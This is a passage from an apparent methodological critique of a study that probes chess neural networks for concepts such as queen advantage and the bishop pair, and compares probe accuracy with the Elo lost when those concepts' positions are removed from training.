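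The prediction errors lead to a similar conclusion. Guessing that a concept's importance equals the average of the other five would give an error of 10.2 Elo. Predictions based on probe accuracy in the regular network barely improve on this, whether or not the untrained network's accuracy is subtracted. Subtracting the restricted network's accuracy instead gives a lower error than guessing the average, with all three probes.

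The team also deliberately chose some concepts that should matter and some that shouldn't, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The 0.92 correlation is the best of nine results, so a new set of concepts would probably give a lower figure.

### What a loss in Elo measures

The correlation of 0.92 is between two effects of the same intervention. Removing positions can weaken a network generally, which would reduce both its Elo and its probe accuracy, whether or not it represents the concept separately. Probing each restricted network for the other five concepts would help check this. If probe accuracy for the bishop pair also fell in the network trained without queen advantages, the loss wouldn't be specific to queens.

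Positions also contain more than one concept. Those where only one side has a queen include many of the most lopsided positions in chess, as well as unusual balances such as a queen against two rooks. A network trained without them also misses practice in evaluating lopsided positions and unusual balances. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed other valuable concepts in this way. A better control would be a second restricted network, with the same number of positions removed from its training data. These positions would have similar evaluations and numbers of pieces but lack the concept. The difference in Elo between the two restricted networks would better measure the concept's own contribution.

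Value confounding could also produce the main correlations. A concept that matters more for the result usually correlates more closely with the evaluation, so a probe that reads only the evaluation will decode it more accurately. Probe accuracy would then rise with importance even in a network with no separate concepts. Retraining could produce the same pattern, because a network trained without queen advantages evaluates those positions less well, so a probe that relies on the evaluation will be less accurate there.

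The labels make the linear probe less likely than the neural network to have relied on the evaluation. Queen advantage is true whichever side has the queen, so it occurs with both very good and very bad evaluations. A neural network can work out from a single evaluation that a position is far from equal, but a linear probe can't. This may be one reason why the neural network's accuracy tracked importance best. However, the bishop and knight pairs are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If the probes had used only the evaluation, the bishop pair should have been clearly easier to decode than the knight pair. It wasn't, which could be because the activations preserve piece locations from the input.

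Even a perfect measure of a concept's importance would not show whether the network represents that concept separately. Of the two networks at the start of the report, only Network A counts material, but both have to learn what extra pieces are worth, and both would lose Elo if positions in which one side has more pieces were removed from their training data. A network might also represent opposite-coloured bishops as a separate feature and still lose only a few Elo points when that feature is removed, because such positions are uncommon or because the feature rarely changes the best move.
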